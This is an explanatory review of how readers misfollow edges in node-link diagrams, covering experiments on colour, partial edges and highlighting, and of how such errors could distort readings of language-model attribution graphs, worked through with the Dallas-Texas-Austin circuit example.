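Colour did not help with every task. People made slightly smaller errors with colour when they counted a node's neighbours, but not significantly so, and they did not improve at all at the node with 17 neighbours. Colour made almost no difference to how accurately they judged path length, and it had no significant effect on response time in any task.

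A larger test used subway maps, whose lines often run together before they separate. Lloyd, Rodgers and Roberts (2018), in *Metro Map Colour-Coding*, asked 285 people whether they could travel between two stations on the New York subway without changing trains. Each person saw one of three versions of the map, assigned at random. One gave every route its own colour. Another gave all routes along the same main line, or trunk, the same colour. The third used different shades of the trunk's colour.

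On journeys where people could mistakenly switch from one line to another, they answered correctly 81.1 percent of the time with separate route colours, 71.3 percent with shades and 68.4 percent with trunk colours. The table compares separate route colours with trunk colours in more detail.

| Difficulty on the journey | Correct with route colours | Correct with trunk colours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two routes swap places | 89.2% | 70.9% |
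| Routes join the same trunk | 68.8% | 52.6% |
| Routes swap places next to an underpass | 85.7% | 65.3% |
| Routes run side by side for a long way | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| One trunk passes under another | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| A route splits into two branches | 23.7% | 46.3% |

Separate colours helped most where lines swapped places or joined. They made no reliable difference where lines ran side by side, but only one journey tested this. They also didn't help at underpasses, which is less surprising because the two trunks already had different colours on the trunk-colour map.

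Colour made things worse when one route split into two branches of the same colour. Many people thought they could ride from one branch to the other without changing trains. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that using one colour for what were effectively two routes confused people. Something similar could happen in a node-link diagram if two edges at the same node share a colour and look like one continuous line.

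The main drawback is that colour can no longer show something else, such as the type of relation. *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* suggests using dashes or line thickness instead in such cases, but the experiment didn't test this. People can also tell only a limited number of colours apart. In a drawing with 100 edges and 54 pairs on the list, the pair with the most similar colours was about 122 units apart in the colour space. In a drawing with 2,043 edges and 11,972 pairs, the distance was only 35.

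### Gaps and partly drawn edges

Designers can also clarify a crossing by interrupting one edge, as if it passed under the other. *Sticky Links*, by Lu, Zeng and colleagues, describes a proposal by Rusu and colleagues that keeps one edge whole and puts a jagged break in the other. Some designers instead give the upper edge a pale outline that hides part of the lower one. Both are reasonable design advice, but no experiment seems to have measured whether they reduce wrong-edge errors.

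Outlines may work worst where edges cross at shallow angles, which is where readers need them most. If an outline extends 1 millimetre on each side of the upper edge, it hides 2/sin *θ* millimetres of the lower one, where *θ* is the crossing angle. That is 2 millimetres at a right angle but about 16 at 7 degrees. At the smaller angle, the reader has to follow the lower edge across a long gap next to another edge that points almost the same way.

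A partial edge drawing goes further and leaves out the middle of every edge. In a common version, only the first and last quarters remain. This removes many crossings, and the length of each piece still shows how far away the other node is, because the whole edge is four times as long. But the reader has to work out which two pieces belong together.

If A–B and E–F were drawn this way, the crossing between them would disappear. A reader coming from A would see the line stop after 20 millimetres and have to find where it resumes 40 millimetres farther on. There, the pieces that lead to B and F are only 2.5 to 5 millimetres apart, so the reader could still follow the wrong piece to F.

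Misue and Akasaka (2019), in *Graph Drawing with Morphing Partial Edges*, tested this method on 12 students with a network of 50 nodes and 144 edges. The students judged whether two nodes shared an edge and selected all the neighbours of a node. The experiment also included an animated version in which the pieces grew until they met and then shrank again. The animation was timed so that the growing pieces did not create new crossings.

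When judging whether two nodes shared an edge, the students were fastest with complete edges, slower with the animation, and slowest with the still partial drawing. The difference between the animation and the still partial drawing was significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either task. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it provides no good evidence of one.

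Earlier results on partial edges are inconclusive. Misue and Akasaka describe a study by Bruckdorfer and colleagues in which people seemed slightly more accurate but slower with partial edges, though the study did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. According to Lu and colleagues, Sathiyanarayanan and Pirozzi found no difference in performance, but people preferred the look of partial edges. Burch, Vehlow and colleagues tested 42 people on networks with directed edges, and *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* cites their work as showing that partial edges can make people faster.

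Edge bundling also reduces clutter by merging lines. But *Towards Unambiguous Edge Bundling*, by Bach, Henry Riche and colleagues, points out that this merging can make it impossible to trace a single edge to its end.

### Highlighting and hiding edges

On a screen, readers can select a node and have the program highlight its edges. This helps prevent several kinds of wrong-edge error. If readers select A in the nine-node drawing, A–B stands out from E–F, so they are less likely to switch edges at the crossing. If they select H, only the edge to G is highlighted, which shows that C–D passes through H without ending there.

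The program can highlight the selected node's edges without calculating which lines look confusing, because the graph data records which edges belong to each node. It can also highlight nodes two or more steps away. *Supporting visual queries on medium sized node-link diagrams* describes a method that starts at the selected node and moves outward to its neighbours, then to their neighbours.

The main experiment used networks of 32, 100, 320, 1,000 and 3,200 nodes. With highlighting, people could quickly answer questions about nodes only a few steps apart, even in the largest network. Without it, error rates were high even with 32 nodes.

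Highlighting can change the colour or brightness of the selected part, or make it move. Ware and Bobrow (2004) found in *Motion to Support Rapid Interactive Queries on Node-link Diagrams* that people were faster and made fewer errors with motion than with static highlighting. But in the experiment with up to 3,200 nodes, the two methods were equally effective, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour motion.

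Federico and Miksch tested highlighting on diagrams of networks that change over time. Highlighting adjacent nodes and edges generally made people more accurate but sometimes slower. This makes it useful when accuracy matters more than speed, though a study that measured only time could have missed the benefit.

Highlighting works less well when the selected node has many edges, because they are all highlighted together and can still be confused with one another. Highlighting a single path avoids this, but then the program traces the path and the reader only checks the result. Both methods also require the reader to choose the right nodes, and neither works on paper.

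A program can also hide the other edges completely, which removes every distractor but also information the reader may need. If the nine-node drawing shows only the path from A through B and C to D, the reader can't switch to E–F by mistake. However, the shorter path through J is hidden too, so the reader makes a search error instead of a wrong-edge error. Fading the other edges is a compromise that makes them less distracting while keeping the alternatives visible.

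### Ranking the changes by their effect on errors

This ranking considers only how strong the evidence is that each change reduces errors, whatever its effect on speed or appearance.

| Rank | Change | Evidence that it reduces errors |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Different colours for lines that readers might confuse | Good where lines cross, join or swap places |
| 2 | Highlighting the edges of a selected node | Fairly good, but for whole questions rather than single edges |
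| 3 | Layouts with wider angles at crossings and nodes | Moderate for a small gain, with an uncertain cause |
| 4 | Circular arcs in a layout that can move the nodes | Good for comparing numbers of edges, but paths get harder |
| 5 | Slightly curved edges | Weak, with conflicting results |
| 6 | Partly drawn edges | Weak, with no reliable gain |
| 7 | Breaks or outlines at crossings | Apparently untested |

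Colour ranks above highlighting because the colour experiments used tasks that depend mainly on following lines correctly. Highlighting may well prevent more errors, especially in large diagrams, but it also makes searching easier, and the experiments don't separate the two benefits. Interactive diagrams can use both.

Drifting from one parallel edge to another is the least studied problem. The subway experiment found that colour didn't reduce it, and a layout that only widens crossing angles doesn't help with edges that never cross. Moving the edges farther apart is the obvious solution, but most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on tracing speed. Until someone tests its effect on errors, highlighting one of the two edges is probably safer.

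## Where could wrong-edge errors arise in attribution graphs?

An attribution graph explains why a language model produced a particular piece of text. Even after software removes the least important parts, the graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, far more than most drawings in the tracing experiments. But readers don't have to follow every edge by eye, because they can click on a node to get a list of what drives it. This prevents some wrong-edge errors, but not all.

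### From a prompt to a graph

A language model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It processes the prompt in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each token.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to draw this process as a graph. The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs from a large stock of features. Only a few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token. Researchers work out what each feature represents mainly from the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature might respond to the word "digital", and another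 might make the model more likely to name a sport.

The features do not fully reproduce the model. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, and each edge is one term of that sum. The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is:

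*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the source's activity, and *w*ₛₜ is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. If the source has an activity of 2 and *w*ₛₜ is 1.5, the edge has a weight of 3. A target with incoming edges of 3, 1 and −0.5 receives a total input of 3.5. The negative edge comes from a feature that reduces the target's input.

Besides features and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the most likely next tokens. An edge shows only a direct effect. If one feature influences the output through another, the reader has to follow two edges to see it, so an explanation of the output is usually a chain of edges.

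### What pruning leaves

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Suppose the output receives edges with weights of 6, −3 and 1 from features P, Q and R. The program ignores the minus sign and turns the weights into shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If Q also supplies half of P's input, it gains another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of influence through P. Q's total influence is then 0.6, equal to P's, and the program would remove R first.

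For the whole graph, the program puts all the shares in a matrix *A* and calculates:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The first term covers direct edges, the second two-edge paths, and so on. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

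The table shows how the threshold changed one graph of the model completing an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph explains.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The same threshold can give a graph of a very different size with another model or transcoder. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a separate transcoder for each layer. Their graphs had about 585 features at a threshold of 70 percent, and they had to lower the threshold to 40 percent to get graphs of 40 to 80 features.

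*DifFRACT* (2026) reports node and edge counts for graphs of an image-generation model. After pruning at 80 and 98 percent, the median graph for a feature in the image part of the model had 310 nodes and 16,297 edges, or about 53 edges per node. The median graph for a feature in the text part had 493 nodes and 61,240 edges, or about 124 edges per node. Although this is not a language model, the counts match Ameisen and colleagues' description of pruned graphs with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

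### Where the lines run close together

The usual layout places each node in the column for its token and the row for its layer. Columns follow the prompt from left to right, and layers go from bottom to top. The prompt's tokens are in the bottom row, and the possible next tokens are at the top.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used the method on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". They labelled six features "Texas", all in the column above "Dallas", in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. The prompt has 11 tokens, including a start marker, and the model has 26 layers. In a panel 240 millimetres wide and 180 millimetres high, adjacent columns would be 24 millimetres apart and adjacent rows 6.7 millimetres apart.

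If all six features were centered in the column, a straight edge from the lowest to the highest would pass over the other four and look like a chain of five edges. A program can avoid this by spreading the nodes sideways, but only as far as the next column.

Edges that skip layers are normal in these graphs, because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute directly to every later layer. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 edges with this transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. An edge therefore has to span almost eight layers on average with the cross-layer transcoder, and about five with the separate ones. Readers of the cross-layer graph have fewer edges to follow, but the average edge passes more rows of nodes.

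A long edge can also pass close to a feature that would make sense as part of the path. In a 2025 review of research on these graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar prompt about Dallas. The model activated "Texas" features on the way to "Austin", but it also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. In the example panel, a straight edge from "Dallas" at the bottom to "Austin" at the top of the next column would pass about 4 millimetres from the lowest Texas feature, which is in the middle of the Dallas column at layer 4. A reader could easily think the shortcut connects to that feature.

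Parallel edges come from features with similar roles. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all have positive edges to the same later nodes. If two of these features are side by side, 3 millimetres apart, and their edges lead to two neighbouring targets the same distance apart, the edges can run parallel all the way up. A reader could switch from one to the other by mistake, as between B–C and F–G in the nine-node drawing.

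Edges converge on any node with many inputs. A feature can receive input only from lower layers, and only from its own token or earlier ones, so its incoming edges all arrive from below or the lower left. If 50 edges are spread evenly over that quarter circle, neighbouring edges are only 1.8 degrees apart, and the gap between them doesn't reach 1 millimetre until 31 millimetres from the node.

The same rule makes shallow crossings more common. In an ordinary network drawing, where edges can point in any direction, about 13 percent of crossings would have an angle below 30 degrees if all directions were equally common and edges were placed at random. The share is this low because edges at wider angles are more likely to meet. If edges point only between straight up and directly right, it rises to about 29 percent. Real graphs are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide. Some graphs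 also break the rule, such as those in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where image tokens can exchange information in both directions and edges can run to the left.

### When can a reader use a list?

Anthropic published the code for its interface, and the circuit-tracer software includes a version of it. The website Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without writing code, and they had made more than 7,000 by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' review. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, the interface has four panes:

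- The first shows the whole pruned graph, and the reader can filter it further.
- The second lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects.
- The third shows the texts that most strongly activate the selected feature, and the reader can give it a label.
- The fourth shows a smaller graph of the nodes the reader has chosen to keep, called pinned nodes.

In the fourth pane, readers can combine similar features into a supernode. For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three "digital" features because only the word's first letter, D, mattered. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average based on the edges between their members. In 15 hand-annotated graphs, Patel and colleagues counted an average of 6.6 groups per graph, with about five features each. One line between two groups of five can stand for up to 25 edges.

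The list in the second pane comes directly from the graph data, so it is correct even when the lines overlap. Whether a reader needs to trace by eye depends on the question.

| Question | How the reader can answer it |
|---|---|
| What are this feature's strongest inputs? | From the list |
| Does this feature directly affect that one? | From the list, if the edge is strong enough to appear |
| Which chain leads from the prompt to the output? | From one list after another, or by eye |
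| Which parts of the whole graph seem connected? | By eye |
| How do the supernodes connect? | By eye, usually with few lines |
| What does a printed graph show? | By eye |

According to Patel and colleagues, people often read these graphs backward from the output. A reader who does this with the lists cannot slip onto a neighbouring line, but can still make a search error. Suppose one feature supplies 50 percent of the output's input and gets 20 percent of its own input from the word "Dallas", while another supplies 40 percent and gets 60 percent from "Dallas". A reader who always clicks the strongest input will take the first path, even though it carries 10 percent of the influence and the second carries 24 percent.

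Readers can also choose the wrong node from a list when several features have the same label. If a reader picks the wrong "Texas" feature and continues from there, the result is the same as a wrong-edge error, even though the reader traced no lines.

Wrong-edge errors are therefore most likely when someone looks at the whole graph to decide what to click, or studies a picture of the graph in a paper or presentation. Readers can check a doubtful edge in an interactive graph by selecting the node at either end, but they can't do this with a picture.

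### What is known about readers' mistakes

There is no known user study, error count or researcher's report of a misread edge in these tools. The risk of wrong-edge errors is an inference from experiments with other kinds of diagrams.

The absence of reports is weak evidence of how common the errors are. Someone who misreads an edge usually doesn't know it, and researchers rarely publish mistakes they correct while working. Many researchers may also avoid tracing altogether, in which case there would be few errors to report.

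Ameisen and colleagues report a different kind of mistake, in which they misread a node rather than an edge. While studying how a model adds numbers, they thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They made this mistake because they were judging features by the texts that activated them. They suggest that such mistakes are probably worse for features with less precise meanings, such as those for the many kinds of refusal. Mislabelled features could well cause more problems than misread edges.

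They also say that the graphs take considerable time and effort to understand. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two hours. This shows that the graphs are hard to read, but most of that time may go into working out what the features mean. In the forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a researcher describes printing out feature activations and annotating them by hand over several days, which need not involve following any lines.

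*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, recommends testing explanations by asking people to predict what a model will do, identify the cause of an error, propose a fix, or write explanations that researchers compare for agreement. The review notes that such studies are expensive and that expertise can distort the results, since specialists may understand an explanation that others cannot.

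These tests would show whether an explanation is useful, but a wrong prediction could come from a misread edge, a bad label or a graph that does not match the model. An experimenter could isolate wrong-edge errors by asking people where one marked edge leads, first from a picture and then with the interface.

### How far do the tracing experiments apply?

The table compares the median *DifFRACT* graphs with drawings from earlier experiments. The last column gives the percentage of node pairs that share an edge.

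| Drawing | Nodes | Edges | Edges per node | Pairs with an edge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Huang's crossing-angle drawings | 32 | 43 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Dawson's drawings | 75 | 150 | 2 | 5% |
| Yoghourdjian and colleagues' drawings where people did no better than chance | 75 | 450 | 6 | 16% |
| Attribution graph, image part | 310 | 16,297 | 53 | 34% |
| Attribution graph, text part | 493 | 61,240 | 124 | 50% |

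The curve-tracing displays were simpler still, with only two curves.

Nobody could trace the edges if a program drew all 16,297 at once. Lines a quarter of a millimetre thick and 100 millimetres long on average would have a total area of about 407,000 square millimetres, more than nine times the area of the example panel. A reader who sees a solid mass of lines will use the list or filter the graph instead of trying to follow an edge.

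The risk may be highest in smaller graphs, where tracing looks possible. Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph had 55 nodes at the default setting. If a third of its node pairs shared an edge, as in the smaller *DifFRACT* graph, it would have about 500 edges. In Yoghourdjian and colleagues' experiment, most answers were already wrong or "unsure" at 200 to 300 edges. But a graph with only a few supernodes is sparser than most of the drawings in these experiments and should be easy to trace.

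The geometry applies directly to attribution graphs, so edges that run next to each other for long stretches should slow readers there too. False attachment seems the most relevant error, since long edges pass many rows of nodes.

The error rates from these experiments do not apply directly to attribution graphs, because most participants looked for a shortest path in a network that meant nothing to them, often without being able to select nodes. Someone who studies a language model knows roughly what its features mean and may notice that an edge makes no sense. But this knowledge can also mislead, since a reader who expects the model to go from Dallas through Texas to Austin may be less likely to question a line that seems to support that path.

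The experiment with highlighting in large networks is closer to how people use these tools, and it also used nodes only a few steps apart. But the average node in the smaller *DifFRACT* graph has about 105 edges, so selecting it can still leave a dense fan of lines.

Some remedies for ordinary diagrams do not fit this layout. A program that widens crossing angles has to move nodes freely, but here moving a node up or down would put it in the wrong layer, and moving it too far sideways would assign it to the wrong token. Colour, filtering and highlighting avoid this problem because they don't require moving nodes.

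### Current practice

Newer tools automate more of the reading. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automated way to group features, and Patel and colleagues gave the job to a language model. Their program shows the model a written description of each feature, but not its position or edges. The model therefore cannot misread a line, but it also cannot use the edges to find groups.

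On 100 questions about capitals, the program found the group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand and found that the program had missed the relevant features in two, while the third graph contained none. They also had the program annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences. Another language model chose the most interesting ones, and people looked at only ten.

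Other tools still depend on diagrams. *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets users define clusters of features and connect them with edges, then test the effect of changing a whole cluster. Neuronpedia now also offers graphs with features for attention, which the original method holds fixed. These graphs can show why the model moved information from one token to another, but they add another kind of node. Neuronpedia lists the strongest contributors to these new nodes, so readers don't have to trace those relationships by eye.

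Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a model completely through its components and their connections. It now focuses more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them. Another is the need to investigate unwanted behaviour by models already in use. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

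Some newer methods have no edges to misread. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, and used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. These sentences can be wrong, and readers can misunderstand them, but reading them doesn't require tracing lines.

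## What does one wrong edge do to the explanation of a model?

Someone who follows the wrong edge in an attribution graph may misunderstand how the model reached its answer. The explanation changes almost nothing if the edge leads to a feature with the same function as the correct one, but if it bypasses an important feature, the reader can expect the wrong result from an experiment.

### From Dallas to Austin

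Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

The table reduces the graph to six groups of features and the output. The weights are illustrative and do not come from the paper. "Say Austin" stands for features that make the word more likely, and "not Austin" for a feature that makes it less likely.

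| From | To | Illustrative weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Dallas | Texas | 6 |
| Dallas | Output "Austin" | 1 |
| Capital | Say a capital | 5 |
| Texas | Say Austin | 6 |
| Texas | Output "Austin" | 2 |
| Say a capital | Say Austin | 2 |
| Say a capital | Output "Austin" | 1 |
| Say Austin | Output "Austin" | 8 |
| Not Austin | Output "Austin" | −2 |

The strongest chain from Dallas is:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"

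Suppose the edge from "capital" to "say a capital" runs close beside the edge from Dallas to Texas. A reader leaves Dallas on the correct edge, drifts onto its neighbour and arrives at "say a capital". They follow the remaining edges correctly and get:

Dallas → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"

According to this chain, the word "Dallas" prompts the model to name a capital, and the model names Austin without first identifying the state. If the reader takes this for the whole route, the two chains lead to different predictions:

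| Experiment | Prediction from the true chain | Prediction from the misread chain |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress Texas | "Austin" becomes much less likely | No change |
| Replace Texas with California | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | The answer stays "Austin" |
| Suppress Dallas | Texas weakens, "say a capital" does not | "Say a capital" weakens |

With the illustrative weights, setting Texas to zero leaves "say Austin" with 2 of its 8 units of input. If the effect of "say Austin" on the output shrinks in proportion, from 8 to 2, and Texas's direct contribution of 2 disappears, the total input to "Austin" falls from 10 to 2. The reader who misread the chain expects the total to stay at 10. A reader who also noticed the edges leaving Texas would expect some effect, but could not explain why a question about Dallas activates Texas.

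### What the interventions found

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the original model, holding each group at a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, which contradicts the misread edge.

They then replaced Texas with California. To find the California features, they made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the true chain predicts.

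In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They automatically sorted its neurons into clusters and set one cluster at a time to zero.

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answer | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Austin | 96.5% |
| Dallas and Texas | Austin | 52.7% |
| First word of a capital city | Texas | 0.2% or less |
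| Neurons that suppress southern capitals | Austin | 98.4% |

Removing the Dallas and Texas cluster nearly halved the probability of "Austin", but "Austin" was still the most likely answer. Someone who misread the graph and checked only the top answer could take this as confirmation that Texas does not matter. Removing the Los Angeles and California cluster had an even less clear effect. "Sacramento" kept a probability of 89.1 percent, compared with about 93 percent when the researchers removed clusters for Iowa or Hawaii. Other routes to the answer may make up for the missing features.

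Replacing features is a stronger test than suppressing them, because the replacement should produce a particular new answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) took prompts about cities in the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin" using 22 hand-labelled features from a Dallas graph. The swap worked for 38 of the 49 states, but when they shuffled the labels among the same features, it worked for none. The 38 is a best-case figure because they tried several combinations and strengths for each state and counted any success, but the shuffled labels had the same advantage.

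Random sets of features changed the model's original answer too. In three of the four subjects tested, they suppressed it even more than the labelled features did, but rarely produced the intended new answer. Merely disrupting the original answer is therefore weak evidence that someone has read the graph correctly.

### Four results of a slip

The example has no edge from Dallas to "say a capital". False attachment can also add a false intermediate step to the explanation. Suppose another model has memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, and the edge from Dallas to Austin passes underneath a Texas feature. A reader who thinks the edge stops at Texas will report two-step reasoning and expect swapping Texas for California to change the answer to "Sacramento". If the Texas feature plays no part, the answer should stay "Austin".

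A reader who means to follow the edge from Dallas to Texas but follows the direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" will miss the intermediate step and conclude that the model memorized the answer. The mistake is hard to notice because the direct edge is real. In the example, that edge supplies only 1 of the output's 10 units of input, but the reader treats it as the whole explanation.

Confusing two edges can reverse the apparent sign of a feature's effect. Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that makes "Austin" a less likely output when it is the likely next word. "Say Austin" features also act late, so the two edges to the output could run close together. A reader who confuses them will think that the suppressing feature helps produce the answer. With the illustrative weights, this reader would expect removing the feature to lower the input to the output node from 10 to 8, but removing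 it would raise the input to 12. The last row of the Llama table shows such a rise in a real model, where the probability of "Austin" went from 96.5 to 98.4 percent.

This error can occur even when features have similar inputs. Arora and colleagues often found that such features pushed the output in opposite directions. With ordinary clustering methods, 10 to 23 percent of the pairs within a cluster consisted of features with opposite effects on every answer considered. Their own method reduced this to 0.1 percent or less. When software averages the edges of such a pair, they can partly cancel, and the reader may see one weak edge instead of two strong ones.

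A wrong edge can be harmless. For example, one of the Texas features responds especially to text about the state's law and government. If a reader follows an edge to it instead of to a more general Texas feature, the chain still goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The prediction for the swap also stays the same, because the experimenters replace the whole group of Texas features. The error would matter only if the reader made a claim about that particular feature, such as that Texas law helps the model find the capital.

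### How slips add up

An explanation that depends on a chain of edges can fail at any of them. If a reader misreads each edge with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of reading a chain of *k* edges correctly is:

(1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 6, the probability of tracing the whole chain correctly is 0.95⁶, or 0.74. About one chain in four would contain an error, although the reader gets 95 percent of the edges right.

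| Chance of misreading one edge | 2 edges correct | 4 edges correct | 6 edges correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 53% |

These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* for attribution graphs. Paths in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs averaged two to four edges, but an explanation often uses more than one path. At *p* = 0.05, someone who had to read all nine edges in the Dallas example would get them all right only 63 percent of the time.

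Slips are probably not independent, because edges in a crowded part of a drawing are all hard to follow and some readers are more careful than others. Suppose half of all chains lie in clear areas, where nobody slips, and half lie in crowded areas, where *p* is 0.10. The average is still 0.05, but readers get 77 percent of six-edge chains right instead of 74, because the slips are concentrated in fewer chains.

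A slip can also make later slips more likely, for example if the reader starts to see edges that fit a mistaken explanation. This doesn't change the chance of reading the whole chain correctly, since the chain is already misread after the first slip, but it makes the explanation worse.

The formula also counts harmless slips as failures, such as a slip to another feature in the same group. If 40 percent of slips are of this kind, a 0.05 chance of any slip at each edge means a 0.03 chance of a harmful one. A six-edge chain then has a 0.97⁶, or 83 percent, chance of containing no harmful slip.

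### Which checks catch a slip?

Readers can catch a false or missed step most directly by checking the edge list. The inputs listed for "say a capital" don't include Dallas, but Dallas is at the top of the list for Texas. A chain of six edges needs six such checks, which take far less time than an experiment. An edge may be missing only because the software pruned it, but a pruned edge is unlikely to be the main link in an explanation.

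The weights show the sign and size of each effect. The minus sign means that "not Austin" works against the answer, and the shortcut's weight is too small for it to be the main route. The weights can also show that a reader has missed an input. A reader who thinks only "say a capital" drives "say Austin" has accounted for 2 of its 8 units of input and should look for the other 6. In a real graph, the visible weights may not add up to the full input because of pruning. The software by Hanna and colleagues calculates the direct effects and lets users set features to chosen values, so they can do all of these checks in one tool.

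An intervention can reveal a tracing error only if the true and misread chains imply different results. In the example, both chains imply that suppressing "say Austin" should make "Austin" less likely, so that test can't distinguish them. Suppressing Dallas can, but only if the experimenter measures "say a capital" as well as the answer.

The method that Lindsey and colleagues used holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. They call this match trivial as evidence about the model. It could still expose a misread edge, because the effects match the graph rather than the reader's memory of it.

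An explanation can seem plausible even if the reader traced an edge wrongly. For example, it makes sense both that a city should bring capitals to mind and that a model should have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A reader who keeps only the satisfying explanations will probably discard the errors that lead to nonsense and keep those that lead to a sensible story. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against a related problem by choosing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

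### When the reader is right and the graph is wrong

A reader can follow every edge correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about the Texas example. The graph describes a substitute model built from transcoder features, so it explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. The swap helps test this because the researchers measure its effect on the original model's answer.

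A model can match the original's internal activity and still fail to replace the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing that activity from replacing the original, which requires that the same change have the same effect in both models.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in their graphs matched the measured effect of removing features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same ranking. But when they made the same changes in the substitute model and the original, the differences between them grew from layer to layer. A long chain is therefore harder to read and less certain to describe the model correctly.

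Simplifying the graph can reduce tracing errors but leave out part of how the model works. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven edges between Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter path gives readers fewer chances to make a mistake. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the shorter graph left out. If the original model works that way too, someone who reads the shorter graph perfectly will still miss it.

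Graphs can also leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. That step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed, so checking the edges again would not have revealed it.

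When an experiment contradicts an explanation, it is best to check the edge list first. If the edge the reader reported isn't there, the reader probably misread the graph. If it is, the graph, the labels or the experiment may be wrong. For example, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in the sum 36 + 59, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Their account of the features was only approximate, which could explain that result without a misread edge.

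There is also evidence for the Texas step that does not depend on a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same kind of question through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They again found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and could change the model's output by altering them.
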